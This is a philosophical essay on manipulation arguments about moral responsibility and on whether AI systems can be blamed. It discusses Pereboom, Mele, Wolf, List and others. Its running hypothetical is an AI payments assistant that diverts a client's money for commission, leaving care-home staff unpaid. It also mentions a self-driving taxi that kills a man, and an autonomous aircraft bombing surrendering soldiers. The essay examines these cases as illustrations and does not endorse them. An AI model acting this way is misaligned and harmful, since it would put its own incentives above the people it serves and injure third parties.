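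The argument's two premises are that Plum is not responsible when the scientists press the button and that no difference between the cases matters to responsibility. If both are true, the ordinary Plum is not responsible either, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic world. Pereboom thinks the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that, in all four cases, factors beyond his control determine what he decides. For readers who suspect that the scientists' intentions are what matters, Pereboom describes a machine that formed by chance and does the same things to Plum. He thinks Plum would still not be responsible.

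The designed clerk in the payments case is much like the programmed Plum, and the ordinary greedy clerk is like the Plum of the fourth case. If Pereboom is right, neither clerk deserves blame. His argument therefore does not show that being designed is a special reason to blame someone less.

### The zygote argument

Alfred Mele published a simpler story in 2006. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the universe, so she can work out which fertilised egg, or zygote, would lead to it. She assembles that zygote atom by atom in a woman called Mary. It grows into Ernie, a mentally healthy man with excellent self-control. Thirty years later, Ernie thinks over his options and does what he judges best, which brings about Diana's event. Nobody has interfered with him since she made the zygote.

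Mele's first premise is that Ernie does not act freely and is not responsible for anything, because of how his zygote was produced. The second is that there is no significant difference, for freedom and responsibility, between how Ernie's zygote came to exist and how any other zygote does in a deterministic universe. Together, the premises imply that determinism rules out free action and responsibility. Mele does not commit himself to this conclusion.

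Ernie is a harder case for compatibilists in one respect, because they can't say that a later intrusion damaged his agency. But it is also less obvious that he escapes blame. In *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, Turyn (2026) finds it much clearer that Plum is not responsible in the button case than that an agent designed from the start is not responsible. Cova, in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, argues that ordinary people's intuitions do not support the zygote argument.

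Todd, in *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, tries to support it in another way. He asks why Diana isn't worried that Ernie will use his free will differently, if she really gave him any. Her calm suggests that Ernie could not have done otherwise. One might reply that a mother who leaves her purse with an honest daughter isn't worried either, although the daughter could take the money, but the mother could be wrong about her daughter, whereas Diana cannot be wrong about Ernie. A better reply for the compatibilist is Frankfurt's, that people can be responsible without being able to do otherwise. If that is right, Diana's calm shows that Ernie's act was inevitable, but not that he is blameless.

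### Accepting that Plum and Ernie are responsible

The philosopher Michael McKenna divides replies to these arguments into two kinds. Philosophers who give a hard-line reply deny that the manipulated agent escapes responsibility, while those who give a soft-line reply accept that he does but argue that he differs from an ordinary person.

Frankfurt took the hard line that if a person wholeheartedly endorses the desire he acts on, and it fits with the rest of his psychology, then "it really does not matter how he got that way". On this view Ernie is as responsible as anyone, and so is Plum if he fully endorses killing White.

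McKenna tries to show something weaker, that Plum does not clearly escape responsibility. Pereboom starts with the button case and extends its verdict to ordinary life. McKenna works in the opposite direction, starting with an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Someone who has not taken a side will not be sure that this man is free of blame, since that is what is in dispute. If no difference between the cases matters, she should be equally unsure about Plum with the button. The 2011 work *In Defense of the Four-Case Manipulation Argument for Hard Incompatibilism* describes McKenna's version as having six cases and aiming at a stalemate.

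Pereboom replies that nobody is entitled to give intuitions about ordinary cases more weight than intuitions about manipulation. That seems fair, but nobody is entitled to give intuitions about manipulation more weight either. He accepts that compatibilists with the opposite intuitions can reject his argument without being irrational. He hopes mainly to persuade people who are new to the debate.

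The hard line is quite plausible for Ernie. Someone who met him would find no fault in how he thinks or controls himself, and the only odd thing about him happened before he was born. The hard line is much harder to accept in the button version of Plum's case. If the scientists had not intervened, Plum would have weighed the same options and left White alone. The hard-liner has to hold that Plum deserves as much blame as a man who reached the same decision on his own.

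One hard-line reply is that people excuse Plum only because they look at him from a distance. If they imagine being Plum, they think about his options and reasons instead of the scientists, and this is how people should think about each other. But Plum does not know about the button. If he found out the next day, he might be horrified by what he had done, but he could also reasonably feel that the decision had not been entirely his own.

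### Differences in how the motives arose

Mele uses stories about people whose values suddenly change to argue that Frankfurt is wrong to ignore a person's history. In one, a woman has worked for years to become exceptionally kind. One night, without her consent, manipulators replace her values with those of a ruthless killer, and the next morning she acts on them. She may wholeheartedly endorse what she does, but it is hard to believe she is to blame.

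Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility: Agents' Histories and Little Agents*, restates a condition he developed from such stories. An agent is not responsible for an act if four things are true:

- For years, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
- She was responsible for having those values.
- Recent manipulation, which she did not agree to and is not responsible for, suddenly and radically changed them.
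- Her new values leave her unable to bring herself to do otherwise, or she is able to only because of other values that the manipulators gave her.

This condition does not excuse Ernie or the programmed Plum, since neither ever had other values. It probably does not excuse the Plum with the button, who was often egoistic already. But Mele offers it as one way to escape responsibility, so an agent who does not meet it might still be excused for another reason.

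In the payments case, the clerk with the tumour comes closest to meeting Mele's condition. She was careful with other people's money for twenty years, and then a growth changed what she cared about. Mele writes about manipulators, but it is hard to see why a growth with the same effect should count for less. His condition also explains why a change of character is not always an excuse. The gentle man who inherits a company becomes ruthless through his own decisions, whereas the tumour changed the clerk's priorities by bypassing her judgement. The condition does not excuse the designed clerk, because he had no earlier values to lose.

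Fischer and Ravizza's historical condition is more demanding, because it requires a certain kind of past and not just the absence of a bad one. On their account, an agent makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, she must see that her choices have effects and see herself as a fair target for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. She must also have based these beliefs on her evidence in an appropriate way. A child might form them when she breaks her brother's toy and he gets angry with her.

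Mele doubts that responsibility requires any past. He imagines Athena, who comes into existence by magic as an adult with a full set of beliefs and values and the power to drop any of them at once. If such a being is possible, he thinks, she could be responsible for the first thing she does. He also describes Phil, a generous man who believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves resentment or gratitude. Surgeons secretly implant the opposite belief overnight, and the next morning Phil builds houses for charity, as he often does. Few people would deny him credit for his work because the belief came from surgery. In *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), Fischer nevertheless defends the view that responsibility requires the right kind of past.

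Fischer argues that Plum is responsible when he is programmed but not when he is manipulated with a button, because the button takes away his ownership of the decision. Pereboom answers that people behave badly after their team loses and generously after good news, and nobody thinks this stops their decisions from being their own. If a brief outside influence were enough to remove ownership, people would rarely own what they do.

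Pereboom also denies that the button gives Plum an irresistible urge. The scientists calculate the least egoism that will guarantee the murder, fifteen units, and induce exactly that much. If Plum had just received a large pay rise, it would have taken sixteen units, and with fifteen he would have spared White. His reasoning is still sensitive to his situation, which the scientists know.

This answers the objection that Plum has lost all control, but the comparison with bad news is weaker. A man upset about a football match can notice his mood and distrust his temper for the evening, whereas Plum doesn't know that anything has happened to him. The disgusting smell is a closer match, since people may not notice how it affects their judgement. But if a killer would have spared his victim had it not been for a smell, many people would probably blame him somewhat less.

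#### Two recent replies

Turyn uses the idea of masking to explain why the button should matter. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, but the foam masks its fragility by keeping it from breaking when dropped. A person's abilities can be masked too. A paramedic handcuffed to a lamp post by someone else still knows how to save a choking man, but he cannot use that ability and is not to blame for the man's death. If he handcuffed himself to avoid helping, he is to blame.

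Turyn argues that the button masks Plum's ability to decide based on reasons while producing something that looks like a use of that ability, much as a fast current might carry a swimmer along the exact route he meant to swim. Since masks come in degrees, this Plum may be partly to blame. The programmed Plum is fully responsible, because his abilities are his own and nothing is interfering with them. Turyn also denies that determinism is a mask. If it were, the fragility of a glass that happened to survive a fall would count as masked, even with no foam or anything else protecting the glass.

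The button seems to reduce Plum's blame without removing it. But Turyn's explanation is open to question, because the button might change how much weight Plum gives to different reasons rather than block Plum's ability to weigh them. Turyn expects this kind of objection and insists that a decision fully uses someone's abilities only if it came about in the normal way. Critics may reply that this assumes the difference between Plum with the button and ordinary Plum instead of explaining it.

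Buckareff goes further and argues that the Plum with the button does not act intentionally. He compares Plum to a man in an example by the philosopher Christopher Peacocke. A neurophysiologist reads the man's intentions and decides to produce the movements he intends. The man's arm moves as he meant it to, but only because someone else chose to move it, so he has not really acted. Buckareff thinks Plum's decision likewise depends on someone else's choice and so isn't an exercise of his own agency. However, the neurophysiologist takes over the step between intending and moving, while the scientists leave Plum to think and decide after they press the button. Plum plans a murder and carries it out, so it is odd to say he did not do so intentionally.

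Matheson (2018) points out in *The Threat from Manipulation Arguments* that a manipulated agent who meets a compatibilist's conditions for responsibility but is not responsible is a counterexample to those conditions, however much he differs from ordinary people. Even if a soft-line reply succeeds, then, the compatibilist has to add a condition that the manipulated agent fails. Turyn requires that the agent's abilities are not masked.

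### The intentions of another agent

Perhaps what matters is that someone else wanted the act to happen. Robyn Waller argued in 2014 that Ernie differs significantly from an ordinary person in a deterministic world because Diana had an effective intention to bring about his act. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (2024) groups several views of this kind, on which being subject to another agent's will affects a person's freedom and responsibility, and raises challenges for them.

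This reply is attractive because it lets us excuse Ernie and the first two Plums without excusing everyone else. Its verdict on the Plum whose community trained him is less clear, because his neighbours wanted him to be selfish but presumably did not want him to kill anybody.

Pereboom's machine with no designer is a problem for the view that a designer's intentions reduce blame. Fischer raises a similar difficulty in *Zygote Argument Remixed*, where he argues that the distant intentions of the people who created Ernie don't affect whether he is responsible as an adult. Suppose a second zygote, identical to Ernie's, forms by chance in an identical universe. The two men grow up with the same character, think the same thoughts and act the same way for the same reasons. It would be strange to blame only the one nobody planned.

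The philosopher Eddy Nahmias suggested that manipulators might also matter because people assume they would adjust their methods to get what they want. If Plum had been kinder, the scientists would have turned up the dial, so White would have died whatever Plum was like. An ordinary upbringing is not adjusted in this way to secure a particular result. Pereboom responds by stipulating that the equipment cannot produce more than fifteen units, and he still thinks Plum is not responsible. But the suggestion may explain part of the original intuition. On this account, the difference is how firmly the manipulators control the outcome, and a device with no intentions could have the same kind of control.

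A manipulator also gives people someone else to blame. King (2015), in *Manipulation Arguments and the Moral Standing to Blame*, notes that responsibility for wrongdoing is not a fixed amount that people divide between them. If two men plan a burglary together, neither is half as guilty as a man who plans one alone. People who are angry at Diana may feel less anger at Ernie, but this does not show that he deserves less.

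Latham and Tierney (2021), in *Defusing Existential and Universal Threats to Compatibilism*, point out that manipulation stories usually have one victim, while determinism would apply to everyone. This matters on views like Strawson's, which tie responsibility to the practice of holding people responsible, because such a practice can make an exception of one strange person but not of everybody. The difference is real, though some will find it odd that Ernie's blame could depend on how many other people Diana designed.

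### Whether manipulation reduces blame

Most of these arguments treat responsibility as all or nothing. In 2011 Patrick Todd proposed a version that needs only mitigation. Suppose you see Plum kill White and rate his blame at seven out of ten. Then you learn that scientists programmed him from the beginning of his life to reason as he did. You may not drop your rating to zero, but you might well lower it to four, or at least to six. Todd thinks that any drop at all is enough to refute compatibilism. His argument has three premises:

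1. If the programming reduces Plum's blame, then determinism by itself reduces blame.
2. If determinism reduces blame, then compatibilism is false.
3. The programming does reduce Plum's blame.

Compatibilists might try to reject the second premise by holding that determinism reduces everyone's blame without removing it. Todd replies that they would have to explain why determinism doesn't remove blame entirely. If a person is less to blame because his character comes partly from factors beyond his control, he should not be to blame at all when it comes entirely from such factors.

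Tierney (2012), in *A maneuver around the modified manipulation argument*, answers that Todd has helped the compatibilist. If blame comes in degrees, a compatibilist can explain people's discomfort about blaming Plum by saying that he deserves less blame, without admitting that he deserves none. Justin Capes develops a view he calls mitigating soft compatibilism, on which determinism leaves people responsible but makes them less blameworthy and less praiseworthy. Khoury, in *Manipulation and mitigation* (2013), thinks that Tierney's answer fails, but that a parallel argument for compatibilism is just as strong as Todd's. One such argument is that incompatibilism implies a programmed Plum deserves no blame, so anyone who still rates his blame at four, or even one, has a reason to reject incompatibilism.

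Todd is right to demand an explanation, and a compatibilist can give one. Suppose a person's blame depends partly on how well he can control himself now and partly on whether he helped form his own character. Someone who had no part in forming his character would then be less to blame, but he would still bear some blame if he could control himself. The compatibilist must also show that responsibility does depend on both factors.

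The lower rating also may not measure what Plum deserves. People may feel sorry for him, or may now be angrier with the scientists, and their ratings of his blame on a ten-point scale will reflect those feelings too.

The most important part of Todd's argument for the designed clerk is the first premise, that design and ordinary causes are on a par. If it is true, any reduction in his blame applies to everyone else too. If his blame falls from seven to four, for example, so does the greedy clerk's, and the two remain equally to blame. Someone who thinks the designed clerk deserves more leniency than the greedy clerk must therefore reject this premise. The best reasons found so far for rejecting it, such as damage to present abilities or the sudden loss of earlier values, do not apply to an agent who was designed from the start and works normally.

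### Whether a manipulator may blame his victim

A person can deserve blame even when someone else is in no position to blame him. If a father who uses drugs shouts at his son for using them, the son may have done wrong, but he can fairly object to his father blaming him. Philosophers say the father lacks the moral standing to blame his son.

In *Manipulation and Moral Standing*, Todd builds on this idea by imagining a God who writes the whole history of the world in advance, including a selfish murder by Ernie. It would be absurd for God to blame Ernie for playing his part perfectly, and Todd thinks the best explanation is that Ernie is not free. Compatibilists have to say that Ernie is to blame but God lacks the standing to blame him, and Todd argues that they cannot explain why God lacks it. In his view, involvement in someone's act removes your standing to blame them only if your involvement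 was wrong or reduced their freedom. On compatibilist assumptions, Ernie is still free, and God did nothing wrong if the script produces the best possible world.

King gives examples in which a person's involvement seems to undermine their standing to blame, but in neither of these ways. In one, Charlie knows that Linus is trying to lose weight and has a weakness for sweets. Charlie takes him to dinner next door to a wonderful ice cream shop, and Linus gives in. Charlie may have done nothing wrong, and Linus's family may be right to reproach Linus for breaking his promises to them. But if Charlie scolds him, Linus can reply that Charlie brought him there knowing how hard it would be to resist.

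King also objects more generally that if Ernie were not to blame, nobody could properly blame him, including his victim's family. Yet God's blame seems wrong in a way that nobody else's would be, and the natural explanation is that God arranged the murder. Matheson offers three further defences against Todd in *Manipulators and Moral Standing* (2019).

King's objection is convincing, and it separates two claims that are easy to confuse. If the people who designed the clerk complain about the transfer, he can reply that they have no standing to complain because they designed him. That reply does not work against the care home staff, who went without their wages and had nothing to do with his design.

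### JoJo and Robert Harris

Bad upbringings raise many of the same questions without any designer. In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987), Susan Wolf describes JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. His father gives him a special education and keeps him close, and JoJo comes to admire his father and share his values. As an adult, he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him to do this. He acts on his own desires, and on reflection he wants to be this sort of person.

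JoJo therefore passes Frankfurt's test, but Wolf doubts that he is responsible because, she argues, his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. For her, responsibility requires a kind of sanity that includes the ability to recognise and appreciate right and wrong. JoJo's reasoning is intact in the sense that he can plan, deliberate and restrain himself, but he cannot see some of the most important reasons against what he does.

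On this account, JoJo's childhood matters because of what it did to his understanding. That fits the narrower version of premise 4, on which a source matters only for the damage it does. The story then supports leniency only if JoJo cannot see that torture is wrong. This is open to doubt, because he hears his victims beg, and some children of cruel parents grow up to reject their parents' values. If JoJo could have understood but never cared to, he has a much weaker excuse. Even if he could not have understood, his acts still show that he is cruel, so he may be responsible in the attributability sense without being accountable.

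*Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (1987), Gary Watson's essay on Strawson, discusses a real murderer, Robert Harris. In San Diego in 1978, Harris and his brother took a car to use in a bank robbery from two sixteen-year-old boys who were eating hamburgers in it. Harris shot both boys dead and later ate what was left of their food. California executed him in 1992.

Watson first describes the murders, which make Harris seem clearly to deserve blame. He then describes Harris's childhood. His father was a violent alcoholic and his mother rejected him. At fourteen he went to a youth prison for stealing a car, where he suffered repeated sexual assaults. His sister remembered him as an affectionate little boy who badly wanted love.

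Watson thinks that readers who learn this still feel outrage at the man Harris became, but also sympathy for the boy he was, and that neither feeling cancels the other. Harris's childhood makes his cruelty understandable as a response to what people did to him, but it does not make him less cruel. It also leads readers to think that they might have turned out just as badly in his place. That thought may make them less confident of their standing to blame him, since they owe their better characters partly to luck, but it need not mean that he deserves less blame.

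The clerk with the brutal upbringing, who knows that the home needs its money on Friday and does not care, is more like Harris than JoJo. Watson's suggestion that squalid circumstances may call for softer blame applies to the clerk, and it is a reason for mitigation even if nobody can show that he could not understand or could not stop.

The same reason may not apply to the designed clerk. His designers could have given him loving parents and a good school and still made him just as indifferent to the care home. He would have had no more control over his character than Harris had over his, but most people would feel much less sympathy for him. If people judge Harris less harshly because he suffered, then lack of control over the source of a disposition explains less of their leniency than premise 4 implies.

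## Whether an AI system can be blamed at all

Plum, JoJo and the three clerks are human adults, whom people ordinarily blame for what they do, so it makes sense to ask whether anything excuses them. Only an agent that people could fittingly blame can be excused. Suppose a badly wired thermostat turns off a care home's heating on a January night. The bad wiring explains what happened, but it doesn't excuse the thermostat, because nobody could fittingly blame a thermostat even if its wiring were perfect.

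If the payments assistant is like the thermostat, it cannot be blamed for the transfer, whether its developers trained it to make the transfer or a coding error caused it. Anyone who argues that a defect reduces an AI's blame must therefore first give some reason to think that an AI can be blamed.

### List's three conditions for free will

Many philosophers treat free will as a precondition of moral responsibility. The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets three conditions for it:

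- **Intentional agency:** the system pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** there is more than one thing it could do.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does.

A competent adult signing a contract normally meets all three, while a sleepwalker who knocks over a lamp does not.

To find out whether a machine meets them, List adapts an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and asks whether treating the machine as an agent that makes choices explains its behaviour well. Dennett counts anything we can usefully explain this way as an agent by definition, but List takes a good explanation of this kind only as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't give her the ability. He thinks that when we explain behaviour this way, we already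 assume that the agent had alternatives. If we explain why the assistant invested the money rather than leaving it for the wages, we assume that it could have left it.

An intention passes List's test for causal control if the agent would not have acted without it and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. List gives the example of raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. His intention passes the test, but the exact pattern of activity in his brain fails because he would have raised his arm even if a few neurons had fired differently. In the payments case, the test applies to the assistant's preference for commission. That preference controls the transfers if the assistant would leave the wages alone without it and makes similar transfers from other clients' accounts with it. If the transfers depend instead on whether the client's account number is even, the assistant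 lacks control in List's sense.

A computer program may be deterministic, so that the exact state of the circuits running it fixes what it does next. List argues that what is possible depends on the level of description. A description of what the assistant believes and wants fits many different circuit states, and some of them may lead to the transfer while others do not. Both outcomes are possible relative to that description, and List thinks this is the kind of possibility that matters for choice.

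Pereboom would probably not accept this. A rough description of a tossed coin also leaves open how it will land, and the coin has no choice. List can reply that the coin is not an agent. But Ernie is an agent, and he could never have surprised Diana, even though a rough description of him leaves several options open. Still, List's answer works as well for machines as for people. Someone who thinks that determinism leaves people free needs a reason other than determinism to deny that a deterministic program is free.

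List attributes free will to a system only where treating it as an agent explains it clearly better than the alternatives do. Picking the best option is therefore not enough. We can describe a chess computer as an agent that wants to win, but we can describe it just as well as a rule that turns each position on the board into the next. List adds that some AI systems may be so complex that other kinds of explanation are not feasible in practice. This is a little awkward, because a system should not lose its free will when engineers get better at explaining its circuits. His stronger point is that a complete account of the circuits would not make the explanation in terms of goals wrong, just as a complete account of a voter's neurons would not show that she voted for no reason.

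Free will in this sense is not enough to make an agent responsible. List thinks great apes probably have it, but they largely lack the capacity to think about right and wrong. According to *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021), List also requires a responsible agent to make moral judgements about its options, respond to them correctly, and be able to get the information it needs to do so.

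### The taxi that does not care

Altehenger and colleagues need less than this, because they argue only for blame in the attributability sense. They compare two taxi drivers. Travis is human and cares only about profit. He has learned that obeying traffic rules usually pays, but that breaking them can pay better when nobody is watching. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. Travis cannot drive around the man, he would lose time by stopping or turning back, and his passengers are deep in conversation. He runs the man over. Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the same goal and information, does the same.

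Travis is plainly ruthless. Altehenger and colleagues think Tesber is literally indifferent. They rely on the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, who explain good and ill will in terms of intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. An agent is blameworthy if its behaviour is explained by an intrinsic desire for something bad, or by the lack of an intrinsic desire for something good. On this account, Tesber is blameworthy even if it hates no one, because it lacks a desire not to kill people.

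The account requires that machines can have desires. On one common theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about, and Tesber has this disposition towards profit. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that to desire something is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward. On their view, Louis desires his dance partner's smiles if they make him more likely to repeat the steps he has just danced. Many AI systems learn in much the same way. It is less clear that machines can have desires if desires are dispositions to feel pleasure or displeasure, and Altehenger and colleagues say only that the question is open.

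Tesber lacks countless desires, so the account also has to say which missing desires explain what it did. A farmer's crops may fail because it did not rain, since it could easily have rained. In philosophers' terms, there are nearby possible worlds in which it did. The crops would also have survived if aliens had brought eternal life to every creature on Earth, but that could not easily have happened, so its absence does not explain the failure. Tesber's programmers could easily have given it a desire not to kill people, and it would then have stopped, so the missing desire explains the death. A toddler or a dog could not easily have had such a desire, which is how Altehenger and colleagues avoid blaming them.

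This test has an odd result for people. A man whose brain made it impossible from birth for him to care about others would not be blameworthy, even in the attributability sense, because there is no nearby world in which he cares and so his lack of concern would not explain his cruelty. Yet he seems as cruel as Travis. The test may also count too many machines as blameworthy. Suppose a robot mower learns from rewards to cut as much grass as possible, and its camera can recognise hedgehogs. Its makers could easily have taught it to avoid them, so by this test it too lacks good will if it runs one over. Altehenger and colleagues might accept this, since they say it would not be so bad if toddlers and animals turned out to be blameworthy in this limited sense. But if a mower can be blameworthy in this sense, it is less significant than it seemed that Tesber is.

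They deny that being programmed to be ruthless would make Tesber any less ruthless. But they claim little beyond this, since blame in the attributability sense involves neither resentment nor punishment. It can still serve as a protest or start a conversation about what was wrong. Someone could do both with a blameless target, so they add that the judgement must also fit its target, as amusement fits only a joke that is funny.

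### Consciousness and moral understanding

Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that nothing without feelings can be a moral agent. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Véliz thinks algorithms are like zombies in some of the tasks they have taken over from people. Suppose you ask a zombie to stop stepping on your foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. It has never felt pain, so she doubts that it is responding to the reason you gave. She thinks a value can only be an item on a list, perhaps with a numerical weight, to an AI that feels nothing.

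Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies that a being that had never felt pain could still know much of what matters about it, including that people want to avoid it, that causing it is bad, and how it affects what they do. Semler thinks this is enough for the being to know its obligations. Similarly, a blind woman can have the concept of red without ever having seen it. Semler takes a list of the abilities involved in moral understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills. They include following someone's explanation of why an act is wrong, giving the explanation in your own words, and reaching the right conclusion about a similar act. None of these seems to require feelings.

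Véliz takes psychopaths as evidence that intelligence is not enough for moral agency, because they can be clever but lack guilt and sympathy. Semler suggests that they may simply be bad moral agents. Psychopaths do feel pain and pleasure, so if they are not moral agents, their case shows that having feelings is not enough for moral agency, but not that feelings are necessary for it.

Semler's argument about knowledge is convincing. A zombie clerk could know that the staff needed their wages and why it would be wrong to lock them up. Whether the zombie could care is less clear. Véliz follows David Hume in holding that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally. Semler agrees that action needs desires, but thinks a desire is defined by its role in producing action, not by how it feels. Tesber's case depends on the same dispute. If caring requires feeling, Tesber fails to care about the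 man in the lane only in the sense that a falling rock does.

Véliz also fears that blaming algorithms would let the people who build and use them escape blame. That is a real danger, but it is not evidence that an AI is blameless. As King pointed out about manipulators, blame is not a fixed amount to be divided among the parties, so Tesber's programmers could be fully to blame even if Tesber is too.

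### The comparison with companies

People blame companies, even though a company has no experiences of its own. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, uses this to argue that an AI system might be responsible as well. List argues that economists and political scientists cannot make sense of how firms and states behave without treating them as agents with goals, and that this is a good provisional reason to think they are agents. This is a reply to the objection that blaming a company is shorthand for blaming its managers or shareholders. If a water company dumps sewage in a river for thirty years, people along the river can blame the company for all thirty, even if everyone who worked there at the start has left.

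However, as Semler notes, a company has conscious members. According to Gogoshin, List thinks a company can make moral judgements through its compliance department or ethics committee. The people on such a committee know what it is like to be cheated or frightened, and they can be ashamed of what the company did. The comparison with companies therefore supports the claim that a responsible agent need not itself be conscious. But it does not show that an agent can be responsible when no part of it is conscious, as may be the case with an AI.

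### Punishment and mutual demands

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed an atrocity. In his example, an AI-controlled aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have made it clear that they want to surrender. Sparrow thought nobody could punish the machine unless it could suffer. Véliz agrees, and says that locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging", because freedom means nothing to it.

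In The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, the philosopher Zac Cogley argues that guilt helps people correct their mistakes, and that a robot could have a state that serves the same purpose without hurting. The robot would need to represent that it had acted wrongly, and how seriously, and then revise how it assesses such actions. He calls this "machine guilt", and thinks useful military robots would have to respond to human criticism in this way. He thinks whether there is a reason to punish them depends on what punishment is for. If it is meant to improve conduct, criticism that triggers machine guilt might partly serve that purpose. If it is meant to make wrongdoers suffer as they deserve, it cannot achieve this with a robot that cannot suffer.

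An agent can be to blame even when nobody can punish it. Whitman died before anyone could put him on trial, but this does not settle whether he was to blame. Sparrow's point is therefore weak against Altehenger and colleagues, who do not claim that Tesber deserves punishment. It is much stronger against the idea that an AI could be blameworthy in the sense of basic desert, if that means deserving to suffer, because a machine without feelings, unlike Whitman, could never suffer for what it did.

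A related objection starts from Strawson's idea that resentment belongs to relationships in which people expect good will from one another. An AI that wants nothing from us and does not mind whether we forgive it seems to have no place in such a relationship. Gogoshin replies that our actual practices require less than philosophers suppose. We cannot see other people's motives directly, and blame mostly trains them to behave. If a man breaks his promise to help a friend move house because he wants to watch the end of a match, his friend's anger teaches him not to do it again, whether or not he comes to see why promises matter. If reliably following moral rules is enough to belong to the moral community, a robot that does so could belong to it.

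This describes one effect of blame well, but people resent the attitude behind an act, as in Strawson's example of someone treading on another person's hand. We can be wrong about someone's attitude, but it still matters to us.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community assigns to solve practical problems, rather than as a fact about the machine. On this view, a community could hold an AI culpable without deciding whether it is conscious. The paper's model is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused when its owner is out of reach. This may be a sensible way to deal with an AI that has its own funds and no living owner. But nobody thinks that the ship behaved badly, so the practice determines who or what should pay, not whether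 blame would be fitting.

### Language-model agents in 2026

Some of the sceptical arguments are about simpler machines than today's language models. Véliz wrote in 2021 that you cannot persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that it cannot question the goal it was made for. Today a user can often change what a language model does by giving it a reason in plain English, and models sometimes refuse a task and say that it would be wrong. Véliz could answer that the model still feels no pull from the reason. Her main argument survives, but it now has to rest on the absence of feeling, because machines' behaviour differs much less from people's than it did.

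An agent built on a language model can take a single instruction, plan the steps, use tools such as email or a bank account, and change course when something fails. People naturally explain such behaviour in terms of goals, so these agents plausibly meet List's first condition. Critics object that a model may answer inconsistently when a question is reworded, and may only be reproducing statistical patterns in text. List cites a reply by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argued in 2025 that a system trained to predict text might acquire beliefs as a by-product, because an accurate picture of the world helps it predict. They say that whether this has happened is largely an empirical matter. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models had internal representations of places and dates that stayed much the same when the prompt changed. This is some evidence of states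 that work like beliefs, but not of stable desires, and Tesber's blameworthiness depends on what it desires.

Desires are also harder to identify in these agents than in Tesber, because the same model may pursue commission under one set of instructions and protect the client under another. It therefore helps to specify what is being blamed. List attributes free will to the whole running system rather than to the computer, and Leibo and colleagues likewise focus on long-running agents with a memory rather than on the underlying models. The candidate for blame would then be the payments assistant rather than the model it runs on, which may be teaching algebra to someone else at the same time. But if the assistant's preference for commission disappeared whenever someone reworded its instructions, that preference would hardly count as part of its character.

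Causal control is easier to test in an AI agent than in a clerk. Engineers can run the assistant a hundred times from the same starting point, remove the commission in half of the runs, and compare the results. If the transfers stop when the commission is removed, but otherwise continue across different clients and wordings, something like a preference is probably causing the transfers. The philosopher Frank Martela argued in 2025 that agents built on language models already have what he calls functional free will. List does not go that far, and says he aims to set out the criteria.

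Moral understanding is more doubtful. A current model can explain why locking up the care home's wages would be wrong, and it can apply that explanation to a similar case. These abilities make up much of Hills's list. But Semler does not claim that existing systems have moral concepts, and a good explanation may have little influence on what an agent does. Suppose the assistant writes a clear paragraph about the staff's right to their pay and then makes the transfer. It might see the reason and ignore it, as a hypocrite does. Or largely separate processes might produce the paragraph and the transfer, in which case the assistant does not respond to the reason at all.

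Nobody knows whether any of these systems is conscious or can suffer, and people disagree about what consciousness depends on. This is a problem for the argument from defects, because the best case for blaming an AI concerns attributability, where premise 4 is weakest. Premise 4 is more plausible for accountability, but it is much less clear that an AI can be accountable.

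## Whether being designed excuses an AI system

Suppose engineers one day build a payments assistant with every ability philosophers have thought necessary for responsibility. It is conscious, it can suffer, and it understands why the care home's staff need their wages. Someone might still object to blaming it for the transfer, because other people decided what it would care about. If that objection is sound, no improvement in the assistant's abilities would make it blameworthy.

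### Goals a robot cannot drop

Most arguments against robot responsibility rest on an ability that robots lack, such as feeling emotions. Hakli and Mäkelä note in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016) that roboticists can answer by promising to build the missing ability into the next generation of robots. They therefore grant, for the sake of argument, that robots could be conscious, have emotions and reflect critically on their own values. They argue that such robots might still not be responsible, because responsibility also depends on how they came to be that way.

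The argument relies on an account of autonomy, or self-government, that Alfred Mele published in 1995. Mele describes two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is just as talented, but after years of reflection she has decided that she values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to work more, so he hires brainwashers who secretly replace her values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, and she approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they now have the same values and reason about them in the same way.

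Mele explains the difference by saying that Beth's new values are compelled. A value or desire is compelled only if the person's own psychology keeps her from doing anything that would get rid of it or greatly weaken it. It also matters whether she arranged the compulsion herself. A gambler who asks a hypnotist to give him a permanent horror of casinos has chosen his compulsion, so Mele's condition does not count against him.

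Beth lost values of her own, whereas a new robot has none to lose. But Mele also imagines a devil who creates a person with unsheddable values already in place. The devil doesn't bypass her control over her own mind, because she had none before he made her, yet Mele still regards these values as compelled. He extends this to agents whose values someone engineers before they have any control over their mental lives. Hakli and Mäkelä think that robots are agents of this kind:

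1. A robot needs some built-in goal, such as a reward function (a formula that scores its results), or it will have no motive to do anything, including learn.
2. Other people put the goal there, and the robot cannot shed it.
3. The goal is therefore compelled.
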